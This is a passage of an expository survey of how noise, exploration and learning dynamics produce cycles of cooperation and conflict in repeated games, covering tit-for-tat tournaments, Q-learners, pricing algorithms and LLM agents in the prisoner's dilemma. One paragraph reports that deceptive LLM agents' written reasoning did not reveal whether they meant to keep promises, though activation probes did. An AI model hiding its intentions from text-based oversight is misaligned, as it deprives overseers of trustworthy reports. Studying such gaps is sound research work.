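A generous player invites exploitation, so g cannot be too large. Ignore noise and discounting for a moment, and consider a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The partner gains T − R immediately. In the next round it meets punishment with probability 1 − g and loses R − S. This doesn't pay if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R. A partner who defects in every round averages gT + (1 − g)P, which must not exceed R. The largest safe generosity is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

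g = min { 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two numbers are 1/3 and 1/2. The smaller one is the limit, so an agent that forgives more than one defection in three gives its partner a reason to defect on purpose.

Discounting lowers the limit, because the partner gains from defecting now and is punished later. The first expression becomes 1 − (T − R)/(γ(R − S)), which is about 26% at γ = 0.9 and under 5% at γ = 0.7. Players who expect a short game can therefore have good reason to almost never forgive a defection.

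### Remedies in tournaments

The figures for mutual cooperation assume that each player meets a copy of itself. Whether a remedy works against other strategies depends on which strategies they are, and researchers have mostly studied this by running tournaments. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a noisy prisoner's dilemma tournament to find out whether any strategy copes with noise better than tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the strategies that did well were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did.

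Wu and Axelrod compared generosity with contrition and with win-stay, lose-shift, which they call Pavlov. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which successful strategies become more common over time. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster when the other players had adapted. Pavlov was not robust.

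The verdict on Pavlov is surprising given the 90% in the table, and because *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) had reported the strategy's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection. The likely explanation is that Pavlov can do well among copies of itself but badly in a field with many defectors. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates every other round, because each bad payoff makes it switch. The defector then averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round, as much as each player in a cooperating pair earns.

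Contrition, in which an agent accepts punishment for its own mistake, works only if the agent can tell that it made one. Au and Nau point out that programs in a noisy tournament usually can't, because they aren't told when noise has changed their move. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), they give an example in which a player chooses C, noise turns it into D, and the partner defects in the same round. The first player concludes that it was exploited, while the partner sees mutual defection. An exploring agent could more easily tell, because the program that draws its random action could easily record it. Standard Q-learning keeps no such record, so a designer would have to add contrition.

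Au and Nau designed their program to tolerate a partner's accidental moves. It initially assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat, with one rule for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Once the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as fixed. If the partner then departs from it, the program continues as if nothing had changed but counts the departures. A return to the old behaviour resets the count. The program treats the change as real only when the count exceeds a threshold, which was 4 in the best version.

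Averaging the partner's past behaviour would be simpler, but mistakes often cluster. With 10% noise, a player has an 84% chance of making two mistakes in a row at some point in a 200-round game. Two such mistakes can shift a recent average far enough to end cooperation that both sides would otherwise have continued.

The program competed in 2005 against a field of 165, with 10% noise and five runs of 200 rounds. Its best version came third with an average score of 408.0, while tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The two programs above it each had a team of accomplices that sacrificed their own scores to feed them points. Against the 105 programs that took no part in such teams, the outcomes were:

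| Program | Both cooperate | Only the opponent defects | Only the program defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Noise detection (best version) | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% |

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, achieved as much mutual cooperation as noise detection, but opponents exploited it more. The percentages imply about 2.46 points a round for noise detection, 2.34 for tit-for-two-tats and 2.26 for tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat score is nearly what the Markov chain predicts for two tit-for-tat players, although most of the opponents here used other strategies.

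An agent could evade noise detection by imitating noise. Au and Nau concede that their program could not distinguish a "hypocrite", which plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects on purpose, from an honest player with a 10% error rate. An experimenter reading a trace has the same difficulty, since a defection that fits the noise rate may still be deliberate.

### Language models that fall out of step

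Unlike a tit-for-tat program, a language model writes down its reasoning, so its retaliation comes with a stated reason. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, play 30-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs. The game software flipped 10% of the chosen actions, and the prompt warned that players could occasionally take an action they had not intended. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, and others to be benevolent or to deceive. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

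In one silent game between two payoff-maximisers, both cooperated at first. In round 6 one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", as it wrote in its reasoning. The two then punished each other out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

The defection that started this was deliberate, not a product of the 10% noise. It was still exploration, because the agent defected to learn about an alternative, but its partner had no way of knowing that. The next dozen or so rounds look like an ordinary echo, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the pair as two simple machines that have slipped out of phase. In round 20, each agent came to expect lasting hostility from a partner that had so far mostly been copying it, a conclusion that a tit-for-tat program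 could not have reached. The expectation then came true because both agents acted on it. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, each agent's negative view of its partner grew out of the echo.

The agents' written reasoning may not be a fair guide to their intentions. When deceptive agents in the same study promised to cooperate, a classifier trained on the text of their private reasoning did no better than chance at predicting whether they meant to keep the promise. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated the two cases perfectly. Evidently, the model represented something internally that the written reasoning left out.

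With messages, the payoff-maximisers' probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) to 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). If these figures count moves after the random flips, the flips alone would produce about 0.09, and the agents without messages hardly ever chose to cooperate after mutual defection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also compared the agents' intended moves with a library of known strategies. Agents without messages best matched harsh versions of tit-for-tat, including one that answers each defection with two, while agents with messages best matched more forgiving versions.

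The harshness need not come from misjudging the partner. In the prompt, the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, although it always ran for 30 rounds. At that continuation rate, the largest safe generosity is under 5%, as calculated above.

The messages may have corrected a misreading, or they may only have helped the agents time their next move. The spiral model would predict the first, because an agent that learns its partner meant no harm loses its reason to fight. But coordination alone could also produce the result. Two tit-for-tat players stuck in mutual defection have to cooperate in the same round to escape, because if only one does, they go back to alternating defections. A message that names the next move solves this problem even if neither agent has a view of the other's aims.

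The details mostly favour coordination. In the example with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in round 18 both did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret this as an agent flagging an accident, but the message does not mention one. Their statistical measure also favours coordination. Messages from payoff-maximising agents carried 0.49 bits of information about the sender's next action, out of a possible 1 bit, while those from deceptive agents carried 0.02. Because the measure covers only the next action, it doesn't show whether a message explained the previous one.

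A friendly promise may also improve the partner's opinion of the sender, so a change of belief remains possible. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting some agents say only whether their last move was intended and others say only what they will do next. When Arechar, Dreber and colleagues let human subjects say which move they had intended, cooperation did not reliably rise. Another complication is that agents in the silent condition were told outright in their prompt that they could not communicate with their opponent, which might itself have made them more wary.

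The benevolent agents show why it is risky to infer aims from moves. They were instructed not to deceive or take advantage of opponents, but they intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them, so anyone who judged them by their defections would have taken them for aggressors. Part of the reason they cooperated so little is that some of their opponents really were hostile.

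### Error rates that nobody imposed

Language models may also be noisy by themselves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 12,000 ten-round games in which each of six commercial models played against itself, with no artificial flips. They compared every player's moves with four simple strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift) and counted the rounds in which the player departed from whichever fitted best. Dividing by ten gives an implied error rate per round:

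| Model | Implied error rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.108 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.212 |

If 0.2 were a true flip rate, echoes would be a serious problem for any pair of such models. Even two generous players or two win-stay, lose-shift players would cooperate together in fewer than half of rounds.

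But the figures probably overstate the noise, because they count every departure from four strategies as an error. A model that played grim trigger perfectly would appear to make mistakes. So would one that defected near the end because it had worked out that no punishment could follow, and the prompts announced that the game would last ten rounds. Han and colleagues note that the rate reflects end-game reasoning and sensitivity to the prompt, among other things, and they warn against over-reading it.

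The differences between models are also misleading. Grok and Qwen have the lowest rates largely because in about 60% of their games they either cooperated in every round or defected in every round, which matches a simple strategy exactly. Claude Haiku did this in under 9% of its games. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model would carry out tit-for-tat.

Choosing the best-fitting of four strategies after the fact creates a bias in the opposite direction, making the implied error rate too low. Someone who tossed a coin every round would get an implied error rate of about a third instead of a half. This bias matters most for very erratic players. For the models in the table, the bigger concern is deliberate play that is unlike the four strategies.

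### Which agents can echo

A defection echoes only if each agent responds to the other's last move. For agents that consider nothing else, r measures the strength of this response. It is the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. A single defection by A lowers B's chance of cooperating in the next round by r_B, lowers A's chance in the round after that by r_A × r_B, and so on. The echo fades slowly only if both r values are close to 1. At e = 0.025, tit-for-tat has r = 0.95, so between two tit-for-tat agents the effect of one defection takes 14 rounds to fall below half. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 has r = 0.63, and between two such agents the effect falls below half in 2 rounds.

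The commercial models tested by Han and colleagues meet this condition poorly. All five models in the main analysis followed their own previous move more closely than their partner's, though Claude Haiku did so only narrowly. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after it had defected. An agent that tends to repeat itself can turn one accidental defection into a long run of defections without the two agents retaliating against each other. Gemma's tit-for-tat-like play in the silent games may therefore depend a good deal on the particular model and prompt.

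Ordinary Q-learners are also unlikely to produce this echo. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium strategy when two of them play each other, so they have little reason to settle on it. They are more likely to end up with grim trigger, under which an accidental defection leads to lasting mutual defection instead of alternating retaliation.

Some training methods do lead to tit-for-tat. An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed when it improves its own. In learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent also estimates and accounts for how its own change will affect its partner's next update. Two such learners arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. Two agents that have learned strict tit-for-tat can cooperate, but once their actions become noisy,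 a random defection will echo between them.

Language models can also learn tit-for-tat from their training text. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write complete strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of three prompt styles and three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. The models drew on strategies from game theory even when the prompt disguised the game, for example as a trade negotiation.

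In 1,000-round matches without noise, the cooperative strategies that the models wrote from the simplest prompt earned almost the full 3 points a round against each other. With 10% of actions flipped, GPT-4o's strategies averaged 2.62 and Claude's 2.07. At this noise level, two strict tit-for-tat players average 2.25 and two generous ones 2.74. GPT-4o's strategies were evidently somewhat forgiving. Claude's did worse than strict tit-for-tat, perhaps because they often compared their own running score with the opponent's, which Willis and colleagues noticed in Claude's strategies but not in GPT-4o's. The cooperative strategies that Claude wrote for the disguised game earned less without noise, 2.64, but only fell to 2.51 with it.

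## Spells of cooperation and conflict under constant exploration

An echo leaves both agents' strategies unchanged. But if the agents are still learning, a few accidents close together can reverse the order of two value estimates. One agent then changes its strategy, and the other has to adapt.

### How two accidents change two strategies

Suppose A and B are Q-learners that both play win-stay, lose-shift, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate α of 0.05. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, with the temptation payoff lowered from 5 to 4 to make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. For each agent, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 27.74 and defecting 27.36. The values are close because this strategy punishes a defection for only one round.

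Suppose both agents start with these values, B explores with D in rounds 1 and 5, and neither agent makes any other random move:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | C | C |
| **B** | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | D | C | C |

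The values for the state after mutual cooperation explain the later defections:

- In round 1, A cooperates and gets 0, so its value for cooperating falls from 27.74 to 27.52.
- In round 4, mutual cooperation raises that value, but only to 27.53.
- In round 5, B's second accident lowers it to 27.33. Defecting, at 27.36, is now A's preferred action after mutual cooperation.
- In rounds 8 and 11, A defects and B gets 0. B's value for cooperating falls to 27.33, below its value for defecting, 27.37.
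- In round 14, both defect and get only 1. Their values for defecting drop to just under 27.30, and both go back to cooperating.

A's defections in rounds 8 and 11 are retaliation, since A would not have defected if B hadn't. A changed its strategy only because one number fell below another, though an observer would probably say that B attacked twice, A took revenge twice, and the two then fought once more and made peace.

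The renewed cooperation is also fragile. In round 16, the value of cooperating is only about 0.03 above the value of defecting, compared with 0.38 at the start. For about a dozen more rounds of cooperation, a single accident is enough to make defecting the higher-valued action again, so conflicts can cluster even though the accidents that start them are independent.

The number of accidental defections needed to change A's strategy depends on the learning rate. B's first defection alone would have changed it at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.01 it would take ten in close succession.

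A mistaken value can also last a long time, because Q-learning corrects only the value of the action the agent has just taken. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, study agents that use softmax exploration at a constant temperature and don't remember the previous round, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Earlier mathematical models of such agents in effect updated the values of both actions in every round. Goll and colleagues show that when only the chosen action is updated, as in the real algorithm, the agents can cooperate for so long that an outsider would think the cooperation was stable. It is temporary, however, and ends without any change in the game or the agents' aims.

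### Measuring cooperation as a share of time

If exploration and learning never stop, no strategy profile is permanent. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure cooperation by the share of time that two Q-learners with one-round memory spend in each of their 256 possible profiles.

They prove that if the learning rate is small enough, the agents return infinitely often to every profile in which each agent's strategy is the best response to some strategy. The proof relies on exploration, because two exploring agents can produce any finite sequence of moves by chance, including a long one in which one agent appears to play all-defect. If the sequence is long enough, the other agent learns the best response to a strategy its partner never adopted.

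The theorem covers only very slow learners. For the discount factors in the main simulations, the critical learning rate is at most about 0.0003, whereas the simulated agents use rates from 0.1 to 0.2. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the time shares settle at values that do not depend on where the agents started. To check this, they started ten runs from different Q-values and compared the shares after 200 million rounds. The shares agreed when learning and exploration were fast enough, but at low rates some runs still depended on their starting values. An experimenter who watches slow learners for a million rounds may therefore mistake one long spell of conflict for their normal behaviour.

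To predict which regime takes up more time, Meylahn and Schäfer ask how easily fluctuations can reverse the agents' preferences. For each equilibrium they find the state in which the values of the two actions are closest, since a reversal is most likely there. If the smallest gap is larger under win-stay, lose-shift than under all-defect, they predict that cooperation dominates. This gives the condition

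γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

With very little exploration, it simplifies to

γ(R − P) > (T − R) + (P − S).

The left side is the discounted loss from the round of mutual defection that follows a defection. On the right, T − R is the gain from defecting against a cooperator (greed), and P − S is the gain from defecting against a defector (fear). With the textbook payoffs, the left side is always below 2 and the right side is 3, so the prediction is that agents will defect however patient they are.

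Defection should also dominate for A and B in the example above. At ε = 0.1, the smallest gap is 0.38 under win-stay, lose-shift and 1.00 under all-defect, so accidents can end cooperation more easily than they can end conflict. If the payoff for mutual defection were 0.2 instead of 1, the gaps would be 1.03 and 0.24, and cooperation should dominate at the same exploration rate.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the condition on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten runs for each. They scored its predictions with macro F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and at most 0.5 for always guessing the same answer. The score was about 0.91 to 0.92 for predicting whether cooperative strategies took up most of the time and about 0.95 for whether mutual defection did, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether both agents cooperated in at least half of rounds. In many of the games where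 the condition predicts cooperation, the agents spend a good deal of time exploiting each other, each equally often.

The label "cooperative" is also loose, because it includes the strategy that A switched to in round 5, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two agents that both play this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Grim trigger almost never appeared in these simulations. Lasting conflict came mostly from all-defect, so many long conflicts between such learners are not retaliation, although an accident or a partner's defection may have helped start them.

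### Cycles that noise keeps going

Switches between equilibria come at irregular times, but noise can also produce fairly regular cycles. Unlike chasing cycles, these die out without noise. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) models two players who repeatedly choose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, and follow each choice for ten rounds. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, and playing tit-for-tat reduces a player's total payoff by 0.8 per ten rounds. Each player observes N of the other's choices, works out what every strategy would have earned against them, and shifts towards the more profitable ones. Older observations gradually lose weight.

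The payoffs lead the players through a cycle. Against tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation earns 3 a round, while tit-for-tat earns 2.92 because it carries a cost. Once the partner cooperates unconditionally, defection earns 5. Tit-for-tat does better than defection against a partner that mostly defects but plays tit-for-tat more than about a tenth of the time, so the cycle starts again.

If N is infinite, each player knows exactly how often the other uses each strategy. At the forgetting rate in Galla's main example, the swings then shrink until both players settle on a fixed mixture of strategies. At N = 10, chance errors in the samples keep pushing the players away from this mixture, so the swings continue. Their size is proportional to 1/√N, so a sample 100 times larger makes them a tenth as large.

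Averaging over runs can easily hide these cycles. When Galla averaged 100 runs, the result closely followed the smooth curve of learning without noise. The cycles in different runs were out of step and cancelled out, so the conflict shows up only in single runs.

Noise doesn't produce regular cycles in every game. The earlier paper *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) applied the same kind of learning to a prisoner's dilemma in which players could only cooperate or defect. Their behaviour fluctuated around a resting point. Rock-paper-scissors produced sustained oscillations because its noise-free system already spirals towards its resting point, and noise keeps the spiral going.

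These players come closer to misreading each other than ordinary Q-learners do. If a partner defects one time in ten on average, but a player happens to see three defections in ten moves, the player overestimates how often the partner defects. But the estimate is only about behaviour, so even a player who knew that the partner wanted only to be safe would make the same sampling error.

The cycles do not require learning. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, studied a population whose members each keep one of the same three strategies for life. Successful members reproduce more often, and their offspring usually inherit the strategy. In an infinite population the shares of the strategies can settle down, but in a finite one, random births and deaths keep the population cycling between cooperation and defection. These cycles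 arise without any member estimating anything, so even a regularly timed cycle is poor evidence that an agent has misjudged an opponent.

### High prices that depend on a false belief

Noise can also produce what looks like a cartel followed by a price war. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, model two firms whose products compete. If firm i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, firm i sells

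qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ + 0.7pⱼ.

In equilibrium each firm charges 0.77, while a cartel would charge 1.67. Each firm maximises only its current profit, so it has no reason to give up profit now to punish the other. Each also explores by adding a small random amount to its price.

The firms use past prices to estimate how the rival's price moves with their own. Firm i fits a straight line, pⱼ = a + bpᵢ, and sets the price that would be best if the line were correct:

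pᵢ = (1 + 0.7a) / (2(1 − 0.7b)).

The random price changes are independent, so the correct slope b is zero on average, and the formula then gives the equilibrium price of 0.77. Occasionally, both firms happen to raise or lower their prices together several times. Each firm's estimate of b then rises, and it begins to expect its rival to match a price increase. Both firms therefore raise their prices, which makes the expectation look correct. With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula gives 1/(2 × 0.3) = 1.67, the cartel price.

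Near the cartel price, the firms' prices stop rising and are no longer correlated. The random changes gradually correct the firms' estimates, and the firms cut their prices at different times. One firm lowers its price part of the way, and the other later undercuts it. Cho and Williams point out that this resembles the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model, where firms punish. Here, neither firm has a punishment strategy or remembers enough to carry one out.

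A firm can also choose a simpler model in which the rival's price is constant. The long episodes of high prices do not occur when both firms use this simpler model. But firms earn more on average with the straight-line model because it helps create those episodes, so both come to rely on it almost completely.

Both firms hold a false belief that keeps prices high, and the price war begins as they lose it, which reverses the usual account of misperception. An investigator who found misjudgements in the firms' estimates might blame the conflict on them, although correcting them would end the cooperation sooner. Establishing a misperception spiral therefore requires showing both that the agents hold a false belief and that it pushes them towards conflict.

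### One network for 900 agents

In large simulations, designers often train many agents with a single neural network, which takes less computation than training one for each. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) placed 900 such agents on a 30 × 30 grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and chose one move for all of them, knowing only the neighbours' last moves and its own. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. A lone defector got 1 + D and a lone cooperator got −D, so a larger D made defection more tempting and cooperation riskier.

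The agents explored by softmax, at a temperature that fell over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switched off policy updates and measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps. They averaged every result over 30 runs. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration during training increased, and as D increased. Training noise therefore made the agents more likely to defect even after learning had ended.

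They then changed the design to look for the cause. The clearest result came from adding the current temperature and the progress of training to each agent's inputs. With both, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, and rose slightly. With the temperature alone, it fell below its original level at high exploration. The likely explanation is that the same pattern of neighbours' moves means different things at different times. A neighbour's defection early in training is often random, while the same defection later is more likely to reflect what the network has learned. A network without inputs that distinguish the two periods must respond the same way in both.

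Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, gives weaker evidence that the shared network is the cause. As exploration increased, the largest D at which cooperation survived kept falling in the undivided population, but in the grouped one it fell at first and then partly recovered at high exploration. However, the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee counted cooperation as surviving if it stayed above 15%, against 55% for the undivided population. The comparison suggests that smaller groups are less sensitive to exploration, but grouping did not make the agents more cooperative overall.

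As exploration increased, the average gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting also shrank almost to zero. The values themselves stayed within a normal range, so training had not broken down.

The agents' near-indifference makes their behaviour hard to interpret, because they still chose by softmax with a temperature of 0.1 during the test. If cooperation were worth 0.05 more than defection, an agent would still defect about 38% of the time. Some of the defections in the test may therefore have been random choices between nearly equal options. The agents also can't have been carrying on feuds with particular neighbours, since they all followed the same policy and remembered only one step.

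### When noise promotes cooperation

In other experiments, noise made cooperation more likely. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two agents with a one-round memory and a learning rule close to Q-learning. They separated the effect of exploration from that of learning from small samples, two factors that most experiments change together.

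Without sampling noise, each agent updates its values as if it had seen infinitely many rounds of its partner's current strategy. Even under the best settings, such agents reached win-stay, lose-shift from only 40–50% of the starting values. When the agents instead learned from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share that reached it rose to over 80%. The share playing all-defect or grim trigger first rose, then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is more stable under noise, so chance moves pairs into it more often than out of it.

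More exploration had the opposite effect. One of their games has payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2. In that game, their formula gives the discount factor that agents need for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium at all:

| ε | Discount factor must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |

Above about ε = 0.33, no discount factor is high enough for the cooperative equilibrium to exist. So the sampling error in what agents learned was the noise that helped, but only while exploration was low enough for that equilibrium to exist and for the agents to find it.

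Results from Geng and colleagues help explain why sampling noise can either help or hurt cooperation. In a simpler game where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, the rate of switching between them falls exponentially as the batch gets larger. Smaller batches therefore make agents leave both conflict and cooperation sooner. With rare exploration, the agents spend more time cooperating if R + S > T + P. A prisoner's dilemma cannot meet that condition, since T > R and P > S. In the repeated game, the γ(R − P) term in Meylahn and Schäfer's condition provides the extra support that cooperation needs.

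That condition also fits the results of Barfuss and Meylahn. In the game with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2, at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest gap is about 0.29 under win-stay, lose-shift and 0.22 under all-defect. Accidents should therefore end conflict more easily than they end cooperation, the reverse of their effect on A and B in the example above. The learning rules differ slightly, so the agreement is only approximate.

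Agents can also move from constant defection to cooperation without relying on lucky accidents. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove this for two agents that share one Q-table, if the learning rate is small and the starting values are suitably optimistic. With A and B's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and no exploration, it works as follows:

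1. Both agents start by always defecting. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the starting value of cooperating is higher than that, they eventually try cooperation.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation now earns 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, which is worth about 19.5.
3. If the starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 19.5 and 30, cooperating becomes the preferred action there too, and both agents play win-stay, lose-shift.

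A and B returned to cooperation in round 14 through the last of these steps. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that keep exploring at a low enough rate, and found similar behaviour in deep Q-learning. But the shared table makes cooperation easier to reach, because both agents change strategy at the same time. With separate tables, one agent may start cooperating while the other still defects, and the resulting payoff of 0 can make it defect again.

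The optimistic starting values also matter. An agent that began with low values for cooperation would cooperate only when exploring. Two such agents could defect for a very long time while two optimistic ones cooperate, even with the same payoffs and exploration rate.

Noise therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation between two learners with a one-round memory. Fluctuations in their estimates move them between regimes, and they spend more time in whichever regime is harder to leave. The payoffs and the discount factor largely determine which regime that is, while exploration shifts the balance towards defection by narrowing the gap that protects win-stay, lose-shift. In populations like that of Weng and Lee, the network's inputs also matter, because adding two inputs removed the decline without changing the payoffs.

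## Policies that chase each other during training and self-play

In some games, no pair of fixed moves suits both agents. Whenever one adapts to the other, the other has a reason to change. The agents therefore chase each other in a cycle, even without accidental moves or sampling error.

### A raider and a defender

Suppose a raider decides each day whether to raid a store, and a defender decides whether to guard it. The raider's payoffs are:

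| | Store guarded | Store unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Raid** | −1 | +1 |
| **Stay away** | +1 | −1 |

The raider gains by raiding an unguarded store, and the defender gains by guarding only when a raid comes. The defender's payoff is always the opposite of the raider's, so the game is zero-sum. Game theorists call this kind of game matching pennies, after a coin game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

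Let p be the probability of a raid and q the probability that the store has a guard. Raiding earns the raider 1 − 2q on average and staying away earns 2q − 1, so the advantage of raiding is 2(1 − 2q). By the same reasoning, the advantage of guarding is 2(2p − 1). At each update, let the raider add α times its advantage to the log odds of raiding, ln(p/(1 − p)), and let the defender do the same for guarding. A small change in the log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so for small α

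dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2q),
dq/dt = 2q(1 − q)(2p − 1),

where one unit of t is 1/α updates. These are the replicator equations, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population.

Under these equations, ln[p(1 − p)] changes at the rate 2(1 − 2p)(1 − 2q), and ln[q(1 − q)] changes at the opposite rate. Their sum therefore stays constant, and so does the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q). The product is largest at the game's only equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2. A pair that starts anywhere else circles the equilibrium but can't reach it, because the product would have to rise.

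Close to the centre, with x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, the equations reduce to dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. That is motion in a circle, and one lap takes 2π units of t, or 2π/α updates. At α = 0.01 a small orbit takes 628 updates. Wider orbits take longer. If raiding swings between 10% and 90%, a lap takes about 800:

| Update | Chance of a raid | Chance of a guard | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | Guarding increases |
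| 200 | 50% | 90% | Raiding decreases |
| 400 | 10% | 50% | Guarding decreases |
| 600 | 50% | 10% | Raiding increases |
| 800 | 90% | 50% | The cycle repeats |

Plotted over time, this looks like alternating build-up and attack. Each agent in this example responds to the other's exact current policy, so neither misjudges the other's behaviour. Their aims are opposed, and telling each what the other wants would not change the pattern. An observer might still mistakenly conclude that the defender overreacts to raids and then grows complacent, or that the raider mistakes a reduced guard for weakness.

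The individual moves aren't retaliation either. At update 200, neither policy depends on the previous day, so a raid is as likely after a guarded day as after an unguarded one.

The delay comes from the log odds, which are a running total of past advantages. Once guards appear on more than half of days, raiding loses money and the raider's total starts to fall. But the raider still raids more often than it stays away until the total reaches zero, and by then guarding has reached its peak.

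Averages over a full cycle don't reveal any of this behavior because they are the same as at equilibrium. The log odds return to where they started, so the advantages must cancel out, and each agent raids or guards on exactly half of the days.

### Why the cycle grows or shrinks

The orbit closes only if the updates are infinitely small. A real update moves both policies in a straight line, and since the orbit curves inwards, each step ends slightly outside it. Near the centre, each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + α²). The orbit widens by about 3% per lap at α = 0.01 and by about 37% at α = 0.1.

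The drift depends on both agents updating at the same time. If the raider updates first and the defender then responds to the raider's new policy, small orbits neither grow nor shrink over time.

*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) studies this kind of learning, the multiplicative weights update, and shows that in almost all zero-sum games the agents do not stay near the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies agents that draw each move at random from their current policies and then learn what every available move would have earned. In matching pennies, the policies drift away from even odds until each agent makes the same move almost every time. For the raider and the defender, that would mean long periods of daily raids and of constant guarding, instead of small swings near the centre.

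Softmax exploration pulls the orbit inwards. In log odds, it adds one term to the raider's update:

change in log odds = α [ 2(1 − 2q) − τ ln(p/(1 − p)) ].

The new term pulls the raider back towards even odds, more strongly the further it has moved away. Near the centre, this pull exceeds the outward drift once τ is above about α/2. At α = 0.01, a temperature of τ = 0.005 is therefore enough to stop the orbit growing, and at τ = 0.1 each lap is about 45% smaller than the one before.

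Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that in continuous time, two softmax learners with two actions each cannot cycle permanently at any positive temperature. In matching pennies the agents always spiral in to the equilibrium, though the spiral can be very slow at low temperatures. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that an earlier study mistook this slow convergence for a permanent cycle.

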